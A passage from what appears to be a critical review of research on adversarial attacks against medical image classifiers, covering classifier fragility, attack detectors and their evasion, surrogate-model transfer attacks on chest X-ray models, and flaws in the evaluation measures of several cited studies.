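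The two-class X-ray classifier also performed poorly on unaltered images, with an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with 0.94 for Finlayson's network on much the same task. The two-class classifier's 94% accuracy probably reflects a large majority of healthy test images, and its collapse is weak evidence about how a competent pneumothorax detector would perform under attack.

Ma and colleagues give a figure of more than 8/255 for everyday photographs, which would make medical images at least eight times easier to attack. They took this figure from an earlier study of targeted attacks rather than measuring it themselves. Forcing a network to give one particular wrong answer out of many is harder than forcing any wrong answer, so an untargeted attack on the same photographs would probably have needed much less than 8/255.

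Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, made a fairer comparison. They turned every dataset into a two-class task and trained the same six networks on seven sets of radiology images, including chest X-rays from CheXpert, and on four standard non-medical sets. The radiology networks were typically more vulnerable across a range of attacks. Two of the non-medical sets consist of digits, which are unusually easy to tell apart, so the comparison may still exaggerate the difference. Ma's team was probably right that medical classifiers are more fragile, but their factor of eight is not a reliable estimate.

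### Texture and oversized networks

Ma and colleagues offer two reasons why medical classifiers are fragile. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture, which gives an attacker more places where a small change matters. To test this, they drew saliency maps, which use the gradient to show how strongly each pixel affects the loss. In some medical images, the sensitive area was much larger than in the everyday photographs. However, they showed maps for only a few images and conceded that photographs can have complex textures too.

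They put more weight on the second reason, that a ResNet-50 is too large for the task. Its designers built it to sort everyday photographs into a great many classes, and Ma's team found that its middle layers responded to medical images with rather simple patterns. They then measured how the loss changes around an image $x$:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon_1 g + \epsilon_2 g^{\perp}$$

Here $g$ is the FGSM direction for the classifier itself, and $g^{\perp}$ is the FGSM direction for separately trained surrogate models. They raised $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ from 0 to 8/255 and plotted the loss for each combination. The loss rose very steeply around the medical images and stayed nearly flat around the photographs.

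Small changes to medical images raise the loss a lot, which is roughly what it means for a classifier to be vulnerable. The plots do not show that the network's size is the cause. Testing that would require training networks of different sizes on the same images.

Rodriguez and colleagues did this with five networks, each trained ten times from random weights. They used X-rays from the paediatric pneumonia set rather than ChestX-ray14, and skin images from HAM10000. The perturbation budgets below are apparently in brightness steps.

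| Network | X-rays, unaltered | X-rays, PGD, budget 1 | Skin, unaltered | Skin, PGD, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT (5 layers) | 96.4% | 88.4% | 96.4% | 92.6% |
| ResNet-8 | 97.4% | 15.1% | 95.5% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.5% | 7.1% | 95.0% | 38.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 97.4% | 0.4% | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 0.8% | 95.2% | 43.6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that simpler networks are more robust, which would support Ma's second reason, and advise hospitals without security expertise to choose the smallest network that performs adequately. But nearly all of the effect comes from CBR-LargeT, which has a different design, with large filters and none of the skip connections that define a ResNet. All four ResNets did badly on X-rays, including the one with eight layers. On skin lesions, the three larger ResNets are too close together to rank, since their results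 varied by 8 to 16 points between training runs.

CBR-LargeT is shallow but has about 8.5 million weights. Its first layer has 32 filters, the number doubles in each later layer, and every filter is 7 by 7. An eight-layer ResNet may well have far fewer weights, so if too many weights were the problem, CBR-LargeT should have been the more fragile of the two. Something else about its design seems to protect it, perhaps its lack of depth. Paschali's team also found the much smaller MobileNet less robust than InceptionV4 on skin lesions, although they tested with images crafted on other networks. There is therefore little evidence for the advice to choose the smallest network.

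### Similar images with different labels, and fragile patterns

Konz and Mazurowski looked for the cause in the images rather than the network. They defined a dataset's "label sharpness", which measures how similar two images can be and still have different labels:

$$\hat{K} = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\lVert x_j - x_k \rVert}$$

With labels of 0 and 1, label sharpness is one divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. In samples of 1,000 images per dataset, it was about 2.5 times higher for the medical sets than for the others. This makes sense because a small tumour changes the correct label but only a small part of the scan, while pictures of a cat and a truck differ almost everywhere. If images from two classes lie close together, the classifier's boundary has to pass close to both, and a small perturbation is more likely to move an image across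 it. Across the datasets, classifiers were less robust where label sharpness was higher.

This is a correlation over eleven datasets that differ in many other ways. The measure also depends on a single pair of images, so a wrong label on one of two nearly identical X-rays could raise it sharply. This is a real possibility for CheXpert, whose labels come from software.

A different explanation is that a classifier learns whatever predicts the label, including faint pixel patterns that mean nothing to a doctor and that an attacker can easily reverse. Researchers call these patterns non-robust features. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether these features alone are enough to classify medical images, using a method that Ilyas and co-authors had developed on everyday photographs.

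They first trained an ordinary classifier. For every training image it got right, they picked a class at random, used 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 to make the classifier assign that class, and relabelled the image to match. A normal X-ray relabelled "pneumonia" still looks normal to a radiologist. A second network, trained only on these images, can't learn anything reliable from the visible anatomy, because the new labels are unrelated to it. If it still does well on unaltered test images with their true labels, it must have learned from the patterns PGD added.

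It did well on all five MedMNIST sets tested. On PneumoniaMNIST, a thumbnail version of the paediatric pneumonia set, its accuracy averaged over the two classes was 81.6%, where always guessing the more common class would score 50%. A network trained to resist attacks, which has to rely mostly on robust features, did only slightly better on the same set, at 83.7%.

On test images altered with AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, the ordinary networks were right at most 0.04% of the time and the attack-resistant ones 57% to 74%. The resistant networks were also more accurate on images with blur, noise or changed contrast in every set except PneumoniaMNIST. On a set of retinal scans, for example, they scored 60.9% on such images, while the ordinary networks scored 27.7%. However, the resistant networks were 2 to 12 points less accurate on clean images.

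I find this the most convincing account of why medical classifiers are vulnerable, because the experiment isolates the patterns and shows that they predict the diagnosis. It does not explain why they would be *more* vulnerable than other classifiers, since everyday photographs contain such patterns too. The experiment also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, none of them from ChestX-ray14 or a skin collection.

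### Detecting attacked images

Ma also found that attacked images are easy to detect. A detector is an extra program that reads the values inside the classifier as it processes an image and estimates whether the image has been tampered with. The second-last layer of Ma's network turns each image into 128 numbers. The simplest detector passed these numbers to a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees. Another detector rounded the numbers to a few levels, then passed them to a support vector machine, also a standard classifier.

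The kernel density detector instead measures how close an image's numbers lie to those of training images of the same class. Writing $z(x)$ for the numbers, $X_k$ for the training images of class $k$ and $\sigma$ for a width that the tester chooses, the density is

$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

An image in a crowded region gets a high value, while one far from all real images gets a value near zero. The last detector computed local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the image, at every layer. The table shows each detector's worst and best AUROC for telling attacked from clean images across the four attacks.

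| Detector | X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layer values, random forest | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Rounded layer values | 0.88–0.99 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.78–0.97 | 0.65–0.96 |

Ma and colleagues report that such detectors often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks on everyday photographs. The skin result is based on at most 107 lesions and their attacked versions. Ma's team also reports that a detector trained on FGSM images recognised the other three attacks perfectly, but they trained and tested it on the same underlying images. Its training had already included every clean image in the test, which makes the perfect score much less impressive.

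Why would attacked medical images stand out? Ma and colleagues showed with heat maps that the attack moves the region behind the diagnosis away from the lesion to parts of the image that have nothing to do with it. Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, give a more mathematical reason. In a classifier with two classes, the gradient of the attacker's loss $J$ with respect to $z_i$, one of the numbers in the second-last layer, is

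$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = (1 - p_1)(w_{i0} - w_{i1})$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of the class the attacker wants, and the two weights connect $z_i$ to the two final scores. The weights are fixed and $1 - p_1$ is never negative, so the sign stays the same throughout the attack. Each step therefore tends to push $z_i$ in the same direction, until it lies well outside the range of real images. The same algebra applies to photographs of cats and dogs, but when Yao's team tried to shift the internal values as far as possible within a budget of 1/256, the values moved much further for medical images.

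If detection works because attacks overshoot, gentler attacks should be harder to catch. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) found this with CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI. When PGD used a budget of 0.004, about one brightness step, the best detector correctly classified 100% of CT scans, 100% of mammograms and 90.0% of MRI images, but detection became less reliable at smaller budgets. Detection did better than adversarial training on mammograms, worse on MRI and about equally well on CT.

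### Attackers who try to avoid detection

All these tests use attacks that aim only to fool the classifier, but an attacker who expects a detector can try to fool both. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) had already tested ten detectors, on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, against attackers who didn't know there was a detector, knew its type but not its weights, or knew everything. Attackers who knew everything defeated all ten. One detector caught 98.5% of attacked digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When the attacker took it into account, every attack succeeded with changes to the image only about 10% larger.

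Yao's team ran the medical version of this test on the paediatric pneumonia set and on retinal photographs, with an attack that also disguises images by keeping the classifier's internal values close to those of normal images. On the X-rays, five of their six detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.99 against ordinary attacks. Against the disguised images, which used a perturbation budget of only 1/256, the six detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0 to 0.82. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of clean images, the kernel density detector caught every ordinary PGD image but only about half of the disguised ones. The disguised images still fooled the classifier at least 90% of the time.

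The extended version, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023), states that the attacker knew the classifier's weights but nothing specific about the detector. An attacker who also knew the detector could presumably do better still. An AUROC of 0 means the detector rated every attacked image as more normal than every real one, so a defender who expected this could flag images that look too normal, at least until the attacker adjusted again.

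Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, detect attacks using only the classifier's output. They add weak random noise to the image and measure how much the output changes. The idea is that noise disturbs a finely tuned attack much more than a real X-ray. They flag an image if the median change over eight tries exceeds twice the standard deviation seen with clean images. Over three networks, four attacks and three image sets (the paediatric pneumonia set, retinal photographs and brain MRI), this detected 94.8% of attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones.

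The 94.8% detection rate leaves out attacks that failed to change the diagnosis and images the classifier had already misclassified. With both included, the detection rate for X-rays was 86.1% with one of the networks. Leaving out failed attacks is defensible, since they do no harm. False alarms are a bigger practical problem. If one in 1,000 X-rays were attacked, a hospital that checked 100,000 would catch about 95 of the 100 attacked images and raise about 3,000 false alarms.

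Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also claim that nobody can adapt an attack to their method, but they did not try to. Their attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, so a little noise could probably change many of the diagnoses back. Finlayson's high-confidence PGD images would have been a harder test. An attacker could also look for a perturbation that still works on average after random noise is added, much as Finlayson's team had made patches that work at random positions and angles.

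## Attacks without access to the target model

An attacker who lacks the target model's weights can use a surrogate model to create adversarial images. How well this works depends on how much the two models have in common. In the 2018 tests, they had a lot in common, including their training images. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues varied these similarities in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, using chest X-rays, retinal photographs and microscope images of lymph nodes.

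### How a surrogate attack works

The attacker finds out what the target does, for instance that it looks for fourteen diseases in frontal chest X-rays, and collects labelled images for the same task. He chooses an architecture and starting weights and trains his own network, the surrogate, until it performs well. He then takes the X-ray he wants the target to misclassify and runs an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate, which requires the surrogate's weights but not the target's. He submits the altered X-ray to the target. In the version that Bortsova and colleagues tested, he cannot send the target any trial images beforehand, and the attack is untargeted.

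They explain why such images transfer by citing Tramèr and co-authors, who found that the decision boundaries of separately trained networks tend to lie closer to each other than to the images. A change that moves an image across the surrogate's boundary will therefore probably move it across the target's too.

### The chest X-ray experiment

For the X-ray task, Bortsova's team used ChestX-ray14 with its official split of 86,524 development images and 25,596 test images. They randomly divided the development images by patient into halves of 43,657 and 42,867 images, so they could train the target on the first half and the surrogate on either the same half or the other one. They also drew 23,666 images from the second half to simulate an attacker with less data, and 3,989 from the first half to simulate a hospital with a small private collection.

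The networks were Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, two common designs. They took X-rays of 256 by 256 pixels and had fifteen outputs, one for each disease and one for "no finding". The AUROC values below are averages over the classes.

The team first looked for a perturbation budget that was large enough to work but hard to notice. They tried epsilons from 0.01 to 0.06 on pixel values between −1 and 1, which is about 1.3 to 7.7 brightness steps. Without an attack, the average AUROC was 0.75. At an epsilon of 0.02, it fell to 0.55 under FGSM and 0.57 under PGD. At 0.06, it fell to 0.52 under FGSM and 0.45 under PGD. PGD is much stronger than FGSM in white-box tests, but here it was slightly weaker at the small budgets, probably because its many steps fit the perturbation to details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

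As a control, the perturbation values were shuffled among the pixels, which kept the amount of noise the same but destroyed the pattern. At 0.02, the shuffled noise left the AUROC at 0.75, so the damage came from the pattern.

The team chose a budget of 0.02 for the remaining experiments. The changes were then almost invisible in the retinal and lymph-node images, and subtle but visible in the X-rays. The first authors judged visibility themselves by comparing original and altered images side by side, and they recommend a blinded test with medical experts instead. A radiologist who sees only the altered X-ray might well miss the changes.

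Ma's team concluded that medical classifiers are easy to attack because changing pixels by less than one brightness level was enough to fool them. Bortsova and colleagues reply that this holds for white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the model. In their own black-box tests, the perturbation became visible before the attack became very effective.

### Pre-training

Many medical classifiers start from ImageNet weights, which an attacker can also download to train a surrogate. Bortsova's team measured how much this helps the attacker by training target and surrogate on the same half of the data and varying only the starting weights and the architecture.

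| Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, same architecture | AUROC, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Random | Random | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The attack was much more effective when both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, even if their architectures differed. Networks with different architectures can't have started from identical weights, so Bortsova and colleagues think that both retain some of the features they learned from everyday photographs.

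The last row of the table suggests that similarity is not the only cause. When the surrogate and target had different architectures, a randomly initialised surrogate lowered the AUROC of a pre-trained target by 0.19 but that of a randomly initialised target by only 0.11. Pre-trained X-ray classifiers may therefore also be somewhat easier to fool in general, but this is uncertain because the retinal results show the opposite pattern.

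The effect of pre-training also differed between tasks. On retinal photographs, where pre-training raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.94, an attack with a pre-trained surrogate of the same architecture reduced the AUROC to 0.00. On lymph-node images, pre-training did not improve accuracy and made the attack less effective. Bortsova's team suggest that attacks transfer better on tasks that benefit more from pre-training, which is plausible but based on three tasks.

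They did not test skin lesions, but if their pattern holds, skin classifiers should be among the more exposed, because pre-training seems to improve their accuracy. In Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, an Inception-v3 network sorted skin lesions into seven diagnoses with 87.7% accuracy after ImageNet pre-training and 79.2% without it.

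### Shared training images

To measure the effect of shared training images, Bortsova's team always trained the target on the first half of the development set and varied the surrogate's training data. All networks in this test started from random weights, and the target's AUROC without an attack was 0.75.

| Surrogate's training images | AUROC, same architecture | AUROC, different architecture |
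|---|---|---|
| The target's own 43,657 images | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 42,867 images of other patients | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 23,666 images of other patients | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Knowing the target model's architecture helped an attacker less when he had to train his own model on other patients' X-rays. Attacks built with the wrong architecture were already weak, and using a different training set of about the same size hardly changed them.

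The targets trained on only 3,989 images were harder to attack. The surrogates in this test were trained on the other half of the development set. A randomly initialised target fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. A pre-trained target fell from 0.69 to 0.58 when the surrogate had the same architecture and to 0.62 when it had a different one. Part of this apparent robustness may be because these classifiers performed worse before the attack and had less performance to lose.

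A commercial target would probably be pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on a large private image collection. Bortsova's team did not test that combination on X-rays. Their large targets in the shared-image test had no pre-training, and their pre-trained targets with separate data were small. It is therefore still unclear how far private data protects a large pre-trained classifier, which is the case that matters most in practice.

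### Public collections and private hospital models

Attackers can obtain the training images of a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14 or the public ISIC images, so it is fair to assume they have them when testing a research model. For a hospital model trained on private images, a test in which the target and surrogate use the same collection probably overstates the danger. When the two models shared images, architecture and ImageNet weights, the most favourable case for the attacker, the target's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.31. With separate patients, different architectures and random starting weights, it fell from 0.75 to 0.65.

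Even the second figure may overstate the risk to a hospital. Both halves of the data came from the NIH Clinical Center, and the same software labelled them. A hospital's private collection would also differ from an attacker's images in scanners, patients and labels. Attacks between models trained on X-rays from different hospitals would be a better test.

Keeping training images private protects a model only against attackers who cannot get them, as Bortsova and colleagues acknowledge. An employee of the hospital or the software company might have the training set. Many developers also combine private images with public ones, which an attacker can obtain.

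Keeping medical images private also offers limited protection if the attacker obtains the finished model. Minagi and colleagues fooled medical classifiers without using any medical images to craft the attack. They took networks of a kind that others could build from ImageNet weights and used 100,000 ordinary photographs to compute a single perturbation. Adding it to every medical image changed the classification of about 80% of skin lesions and 50% of chest X-rays.

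The X-ray figure understates the problem, because the classifier must have missed most of the pneumonia cases. Half of the test images showed pneumonia, and it labelled most of the altered images "normal".

This was not a black-box attack, because the team computed gradients on the target itself. It is relevant to models whose developers publish the weights but keep the patients' images private. Minagi and colleagues give COVID-Net, a chest X-ray classifier, as an example of an open-source model. When they trained the target from random weights instead of ImageNet weights, the attack was less effective, but a perturbation twice as large still changed 50.0% of answers on skin lesions and 22.2% on X-rays.

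### Advice to developers and testers

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to consider whether users have a motive to manipulate the system's output and whether they could alter its input unnoticed. If both are true, developers should use defences against adversarial examples, even though none is fully reliable. They should also make it harder to train a good surrogate by not disclosing the architecture, the starting weights or the names of the public collections they used. The team also suggest custom architectures, random starting weights and less reliance on public data, provided that accuracy does not suffer much. The methods and data for evaluating the system should stay public so that others can check that it is safe.

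Random starting weights would have lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.75 on X-rays and from 0.94 to 0.86 on retinal photographs. This drop would affect every patient, whether or not anyone attacked the system. That seems a poor trade for most hospitals, particularly on retinal photographs.

Newer evidence suggests that keeping a model and its training images secret may not protect much against a persistent attacker. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 classifiers to recognise manipulated faces, combining six architectures, two kinds of pre-training and five sets of training images. They tested how well attacks transferred between every pair of different models, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With the other factors held constant, shared pre-training raised the attack success rate by 9 percentage points under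 AutoAttack, and by 21 points under a Carlini-Wagner attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. Shared training images added 3 and 19 points respectively. The protection from keeping training images private may therefore depend on the attack, and Bortsova's team tried only FGSM and PGD.

Mamede and colleagues found that attacks using a single surrogate fooled the target on an average of 7% of images with AutoAttack and 20% with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The success rate rose to 64% when they counted an image as a success if any version of it fooled the target, using only surrogates with a different architecture and without the target's full set of manipulated training images. They conclude that hiding a model's design and data does not make it robust.

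The 64% is an upper limit, because an attacker would reach it only by having 60 to 80 versions of every image and picking one that works. He could find that version by testing them privately on a purchased copy of the product, but a doctor who had to submit each one to an insurer would probably attract attention. The surrogates could still share the target's pre-training, and all the detectors used images from the same collection, so a target with private data and starting weights might resist the attacks better.

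Bortsova and colleagues recommend that testers set the perturbation limit separately for each type of image, state how they judged whether perturbations were visible, and vary what the target and surrogate models have in common. They also repeat advice from Carlini and co-authors to specify what the attacker knows and to adapt attacks to any defence. Attacks with full knowledge of the system give a worst case, while surrogates that differ from the target in training data and architecture give a more realistic estimate for a product whose details are private.

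### Success rates without medical training

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of transfer tests on medical images, but its results are harder to interpret. It used DermaMNIST, CheXpert, PathMNIST (tissue under a microscope) and RetinaMNIST to test four convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbouring regions of the image, and three transformers, which compare distant parts of the image directly. The tests covered seven attacks, five perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and every pairing of surrogate and target within each family, for a total of 3,500 configurations. The surrogate and target were the same model in 980 of these, leaving 2,520 black-box tests.

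On CheXpert, the average black-box success rate was 52.8% for convolutional networks and 100% for transformers. On DermaMNIST, it was 95.4% for convolutional networks. Curl and colleagues conclude that an attacker with one transformer can fool other transformers more than 91% of the time.

However, Curl and colleagues write that all models had ImageNet weights and were "evaluated in inference mode without fine-tuning". If so, the networks had never learned to recognise a melanoma or an enlarged heart. An ImageNet network has 1,000 outputs for everyday objects and animals, and they do not explain how they matched these to the diagnoses. If they compared the class numbers directly, DermaMNIST's seven diagnoses would correspond to seven kinds of fish, which come first in ImageNet's usual numbering, and nearly every answer would be wrong before the attack. If they attached a new, untrained output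 layer with seven classes, the answers would be unrelated to the disease. Guessing evenly among seven diagnoses would be wrong about 86% of the time.

Curl and colleagues measure success as the share of perturbed images that the model misclassifies. They do not report accuracy on unaltered images, so readers cannot subtract the mistakes the models were already making. Counting only changes from the model's original answer would have shown how easily its output changes, though not how easily an attacker can reverse a diagnosis.

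The sentence about fine-tuning could be a mistake in the write-up, but the results also suggest a problem. When the budget grew sixteenfold, the black-box success rate for convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%, whereas PGD became steadily more effective as the budget grew in Bortsova's X-ray tests. Counting most images as successes from the start would produce a nearly flat rate. The perturbations did have some effect, since convolutional networks on CheXpert failed on 79.6% of images in the white-box tests and 52.8% in the black-box tests.

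Curl and colleagues think the CheXpert figure is low because an X-ray can have several labels, which would make transfer between convolutional networks harder. But the transformers had the same labels and failed every time, even at the smallest budget. A simpler explanation is that the transformers classified none of the images correctly even before the attack. Mamede and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting only images that the target initially classified correctly.

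The ensemble attack, one of the seven, is probably not a black-box attack, because it combines gradients from all the models in a family, apparently including the target. It succeeded 93.4% of the time in the white-box setting and 92.3% in the black-box setting, and Curl and colleagues take the small gap as evidence that it transfers well. The gap could instead come entirely from the mix of models in each setting. If the attack used the same altered images in both settings, and fooled transformers every time and convolutional networks 88.4% of the time, the averages would be exactly these two figures, because convolutional networks make up a larger share of the black-box pairs.

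## Testing chest X-ray models that predict many diseases at once

Most of the X-ray classifiers attacked so far gave a single answer, such as "pneumothorax" or "no finding". A model meant for general use returns a separate probability for each of a dozen or more diseases, and a patient can have several of them. An attack may hide one disease but leave the others, add a disease that isn't there, or swap one for another, so it is less clear what should count as a successful attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had mostly avoided this problem, and proposed a new measure. Their review of earlier work is useful, but their experiment doesn't support most of the conclusions they draw from it.

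### Sixteen earlier papers

The review covers 16 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021, including work by the teams of Finlayson, Ma and Asgari Taghanaki. Each paper used X-rays from only one collection. Nine tested only two-class models, and nine tested only one architecture. Only five went beyond the white-box setting. Fourteen used PGD or Carlini-Wagner, which can be strong attacks, but ran them with few steps and small perturbation budgets. Two papers tested a strong defence, and five others tested defences that Ghamizi and colleagues consider weak or already broken.

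These counts are a good reason not to generalise from the early results. The review also claims, less convincingly, that two-class tests make models look more robust than they are because models with many labels are easier to attack. It cites Madry and co-authors' paper on PGD, which tested models with one label per image. The review also reverses Ma's results, reporting that the classifiers seemed less vulnerable with more labels.

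Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already attacked a model with many outputs in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, one of the sixteen papers. They tested CheXNet, a well-known DenseNet-121 classifier, on all fourteen diseases in ChestX-ray14 and concluded that it was as unreliable under attack as their single-label models. They measured accuracy and the fooling ratio, the share of images on which the model's answer changes after the attack. Their figures for ISIC melanoma images aren't entirely consistent. PGD at 4/255 reduced accuracy from 87.5% to 0%, so at least 87.5% of answers must have changed, but they report a fooling ratio of 85.5%.

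### k-robust accuracy

Ghamizi and colleagues wanted a measure that gives partial credit when a model finds some of a patient's diseases. Write $y$ for the list of true labels, with 1 for each disease present and 0 for each absent, and $\hat{y}$ for the model's probabilities. $T_k$ picks the $k$ labels with the highest values. The k-accuracy of an image is

$$acc_k(x) = \frac{|T_k(y) \cap T_k(\hat{y})|}{k}$$

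and k-robust accuracy is its average over attacked images.

Suppose an X-ray shows effusion and atelectasis, and the model ranks effusion first, infiltration second and atelectasis third. At $k=2$, one of the model's top two labels is correct, so the score is 1/2. An attack then changes the model's top three to infiltration, effusion and emphysema, in that order. The score at $k=2$ is still 1/2, although atelectasis has dropped out of the top three.

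The score is harder to compute at $k=1$ and $k=3$ because this patient has two diseases. At $k=1$, effusion and atelectasis tie for the top true label, so the unattacked model scores 1 if the software chooses effusion and 0 if it chooses atelectasis. At $k=3$, the software has to fill the third place with a disease the patient doesn't have. If it picks hernia, the model scores 2/3 before the attack and 1/3 after it. If it picks infiltration, the model scores 1 before the attack, partly for a wrong diagnosis.

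### Six models on the same X-rays

Ghamizi and colleagues tested six DenseNet-121 networks downloaded from an open-source library of chest X-ray collections and models, described in *TorchXRayVision* (2021). The library's developers trained five of the networks on one collection each: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC-CXR and a pneumonia set from the RSNA. They trained the sixth, which Ghamizi's team calls AllD, on several collections. Each network has 18 outputs.

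The team drew 5,120 test images at random from each of three collections, ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest. They used PGD with a budget of 1/255 and 25 steps. In the main experiment, they attacked the ChestX-ray14 images using each of six networks and tested the altered images on all six. The table shows each network's k-robust accuracy against attacks made using that network, and the range for attacks made using the other five.

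| Target model's training data | Top-1, own attack | Top-1, other networks' attacks | Top-3, own attack | Top-3, other networks' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.78% | 15.66–15.81% | 21.41% | 21.59–21.75% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 1.31–1.38% | 6.28% | 6.09–6.41% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 9.00–9.97% | 34.94% | 34.88–35.41% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 8.16% | 8.00–8.47% | 27.94% | 27.00–27.47% |
| RSNA pneumonia | 8.09% | 7.09–7.28% | 21.16% | 26.06–27.62% |
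| AllD | 4.78% | 2.25–2.53% | 32.12% | 36.12–36.78% |

By top-1 accuracy, the ChestX-ray14 model looks the most robust and the CheXpert model the least. By top-3 accuracy, the PadChest model does best under its own attack, and AllD does best on average over all attacks. Ghamizi's team concluded that robustness depends heavily on the training data and the measure used, and that earlier claims of a 100% success rate for PGD are "far from true".

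Scores also varied greatly with the test images. The ChestX-ray14 model had a top-1 robust accuracy of 34.38% on CheXpert images but 3.31% on PadChest images. The PadChest model's top-3 robust accuracy rose to 53.59% on PadChest's own images. Ghamizi and colleagues write that CheXpert images were the most vulnerable for every model except the one trained on ChestX-ray14, but by their top-1 figures, CheXpert images were the most vulnerable for only three of the six models.

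They also compared the AllD DenseNet with a ResNet-50 trained on the same data, and neither was consistently better across the three collections. The library's ResNet takes images of 512 by 512 pixels and its DenseNet takes images of 224 by 224, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of image size. The larger image gives an attacker about five times as many pixels to change.

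### Did the attack do anything?

Ghamizi and colleagues do not report k-accuracy on unaltered images. They state only that all their models have an average AUROC above 0.79, which can't be converted into k-accuracy. A top-1 robust accuracy of 13.78% could therefore be a drop from 80% or from 16%.

The table suggests the second. Attacks made on five different networks left the ChestX-ray14 model with almost the same top-1 accuracy, between 15.66% and 15.81%, a difference of about eight images. Attacks made on surrogates trained on different collections would normally do different amounts of damage, as Bortsova's experiments showed. If the transferred attacks had almost no effect, the model's accuracy on unaltered images was probably about 16%, and the white-box attack on it spoiled only about an eighth of the correct answers. For three of the models (CheXpert, RSNA and AllD), the white-box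 attack left more top-1 answers correct than the transferred attacks did, whereas an effective white-box attack should leave fewer.

The labels are a likely cause of the low accuracy. Ghamizi's team describes each ChestX-ray14 image as having one, two or three annotated diseases, but more than half of the images have no finding. For these, all 18 true labels are tied at 0, so the "top true label" is whichever one the software returns. A random ranking would match it 5.6% of the time (1 in 18) and would score 16.7% at top-3. On images with one disease, the other two labels in the true top 3 are fillers tied at 0, so even a perfect model would average only about 41% at top-3 if it matched those two by chance.

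Some of these scores have little to do with diagnosis. According to *TorchXRayVision*, the RSNA set has only two labels, pneumonia and lung opacity, and a model's outputs for diseases missing from its training data are meaningless. ChestX-ray14 has no label for lung opacity, and only 1.2% of its images are labeled pneumonia. The RSNA model still scored 8.09% at top-1 under attack, so most of its correct answers must be due to chance, through tied labels or untrained outputs. The CheXpert model was also not trained to predict seven of the fourteen ChestX-ray14 diseases, including infiltration, the most common one. This may explain part of its very low score, but not all of it, because the MIMIC-CXR model lacks the same seven and scored 8.16%.

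This could also mislead other testers, because researchers still use the library. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) compared ten models, including one from the library, across public and private collections in several countries.

A perfect attacker would do at least as well with a larger budget, because any change allowed at 0.5/255 is also allowed at 4/255. But when Ghamizi and colleagues raised the budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, apparently on the AllD model, top-1 robust accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06%, while top-3 fell from 34.56% to 13%. They suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

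A simpler explanation lies in how the scores are measured. The PGD attack is designed to raise the total loss over all 18 outputs, regardless of which label ranks first. If a stronger attack scrambles the order of the labels, both scores should move towards those of a random ranking, 5.6% for top-1 and 16.7% for top-3. The top-1 score rose from below 5.6%, and the top-3 score fell from above 16.7%. The attack may therefore have been working at 4/255 without the top-1 score showing it.

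The pixel scale may also have caused problems. The library's models expect values from −1,024 to 1,024, so one brightness step is about 8 units. A tester who forgot this and changed each value by only 1/255 of a unit would in effect be testing unaltered images. This mistake could explain the weak results at 1/255, but probably not the large fall in top-3 accuracy at 4/255.

### Aiming at diseases that rarely occur together

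Ghamizi and colleagues also argue that mistaking one disease for another that often accompanies it may do less harm than mistaking it for an unrelated one. They therefore counted how often each pair of diseases occurs together in ChestX-ray14, then inverted and rescaled the counts to get a matrix $C$. A high value in $C$ means that two diseases rarely appear on the same X-ray.

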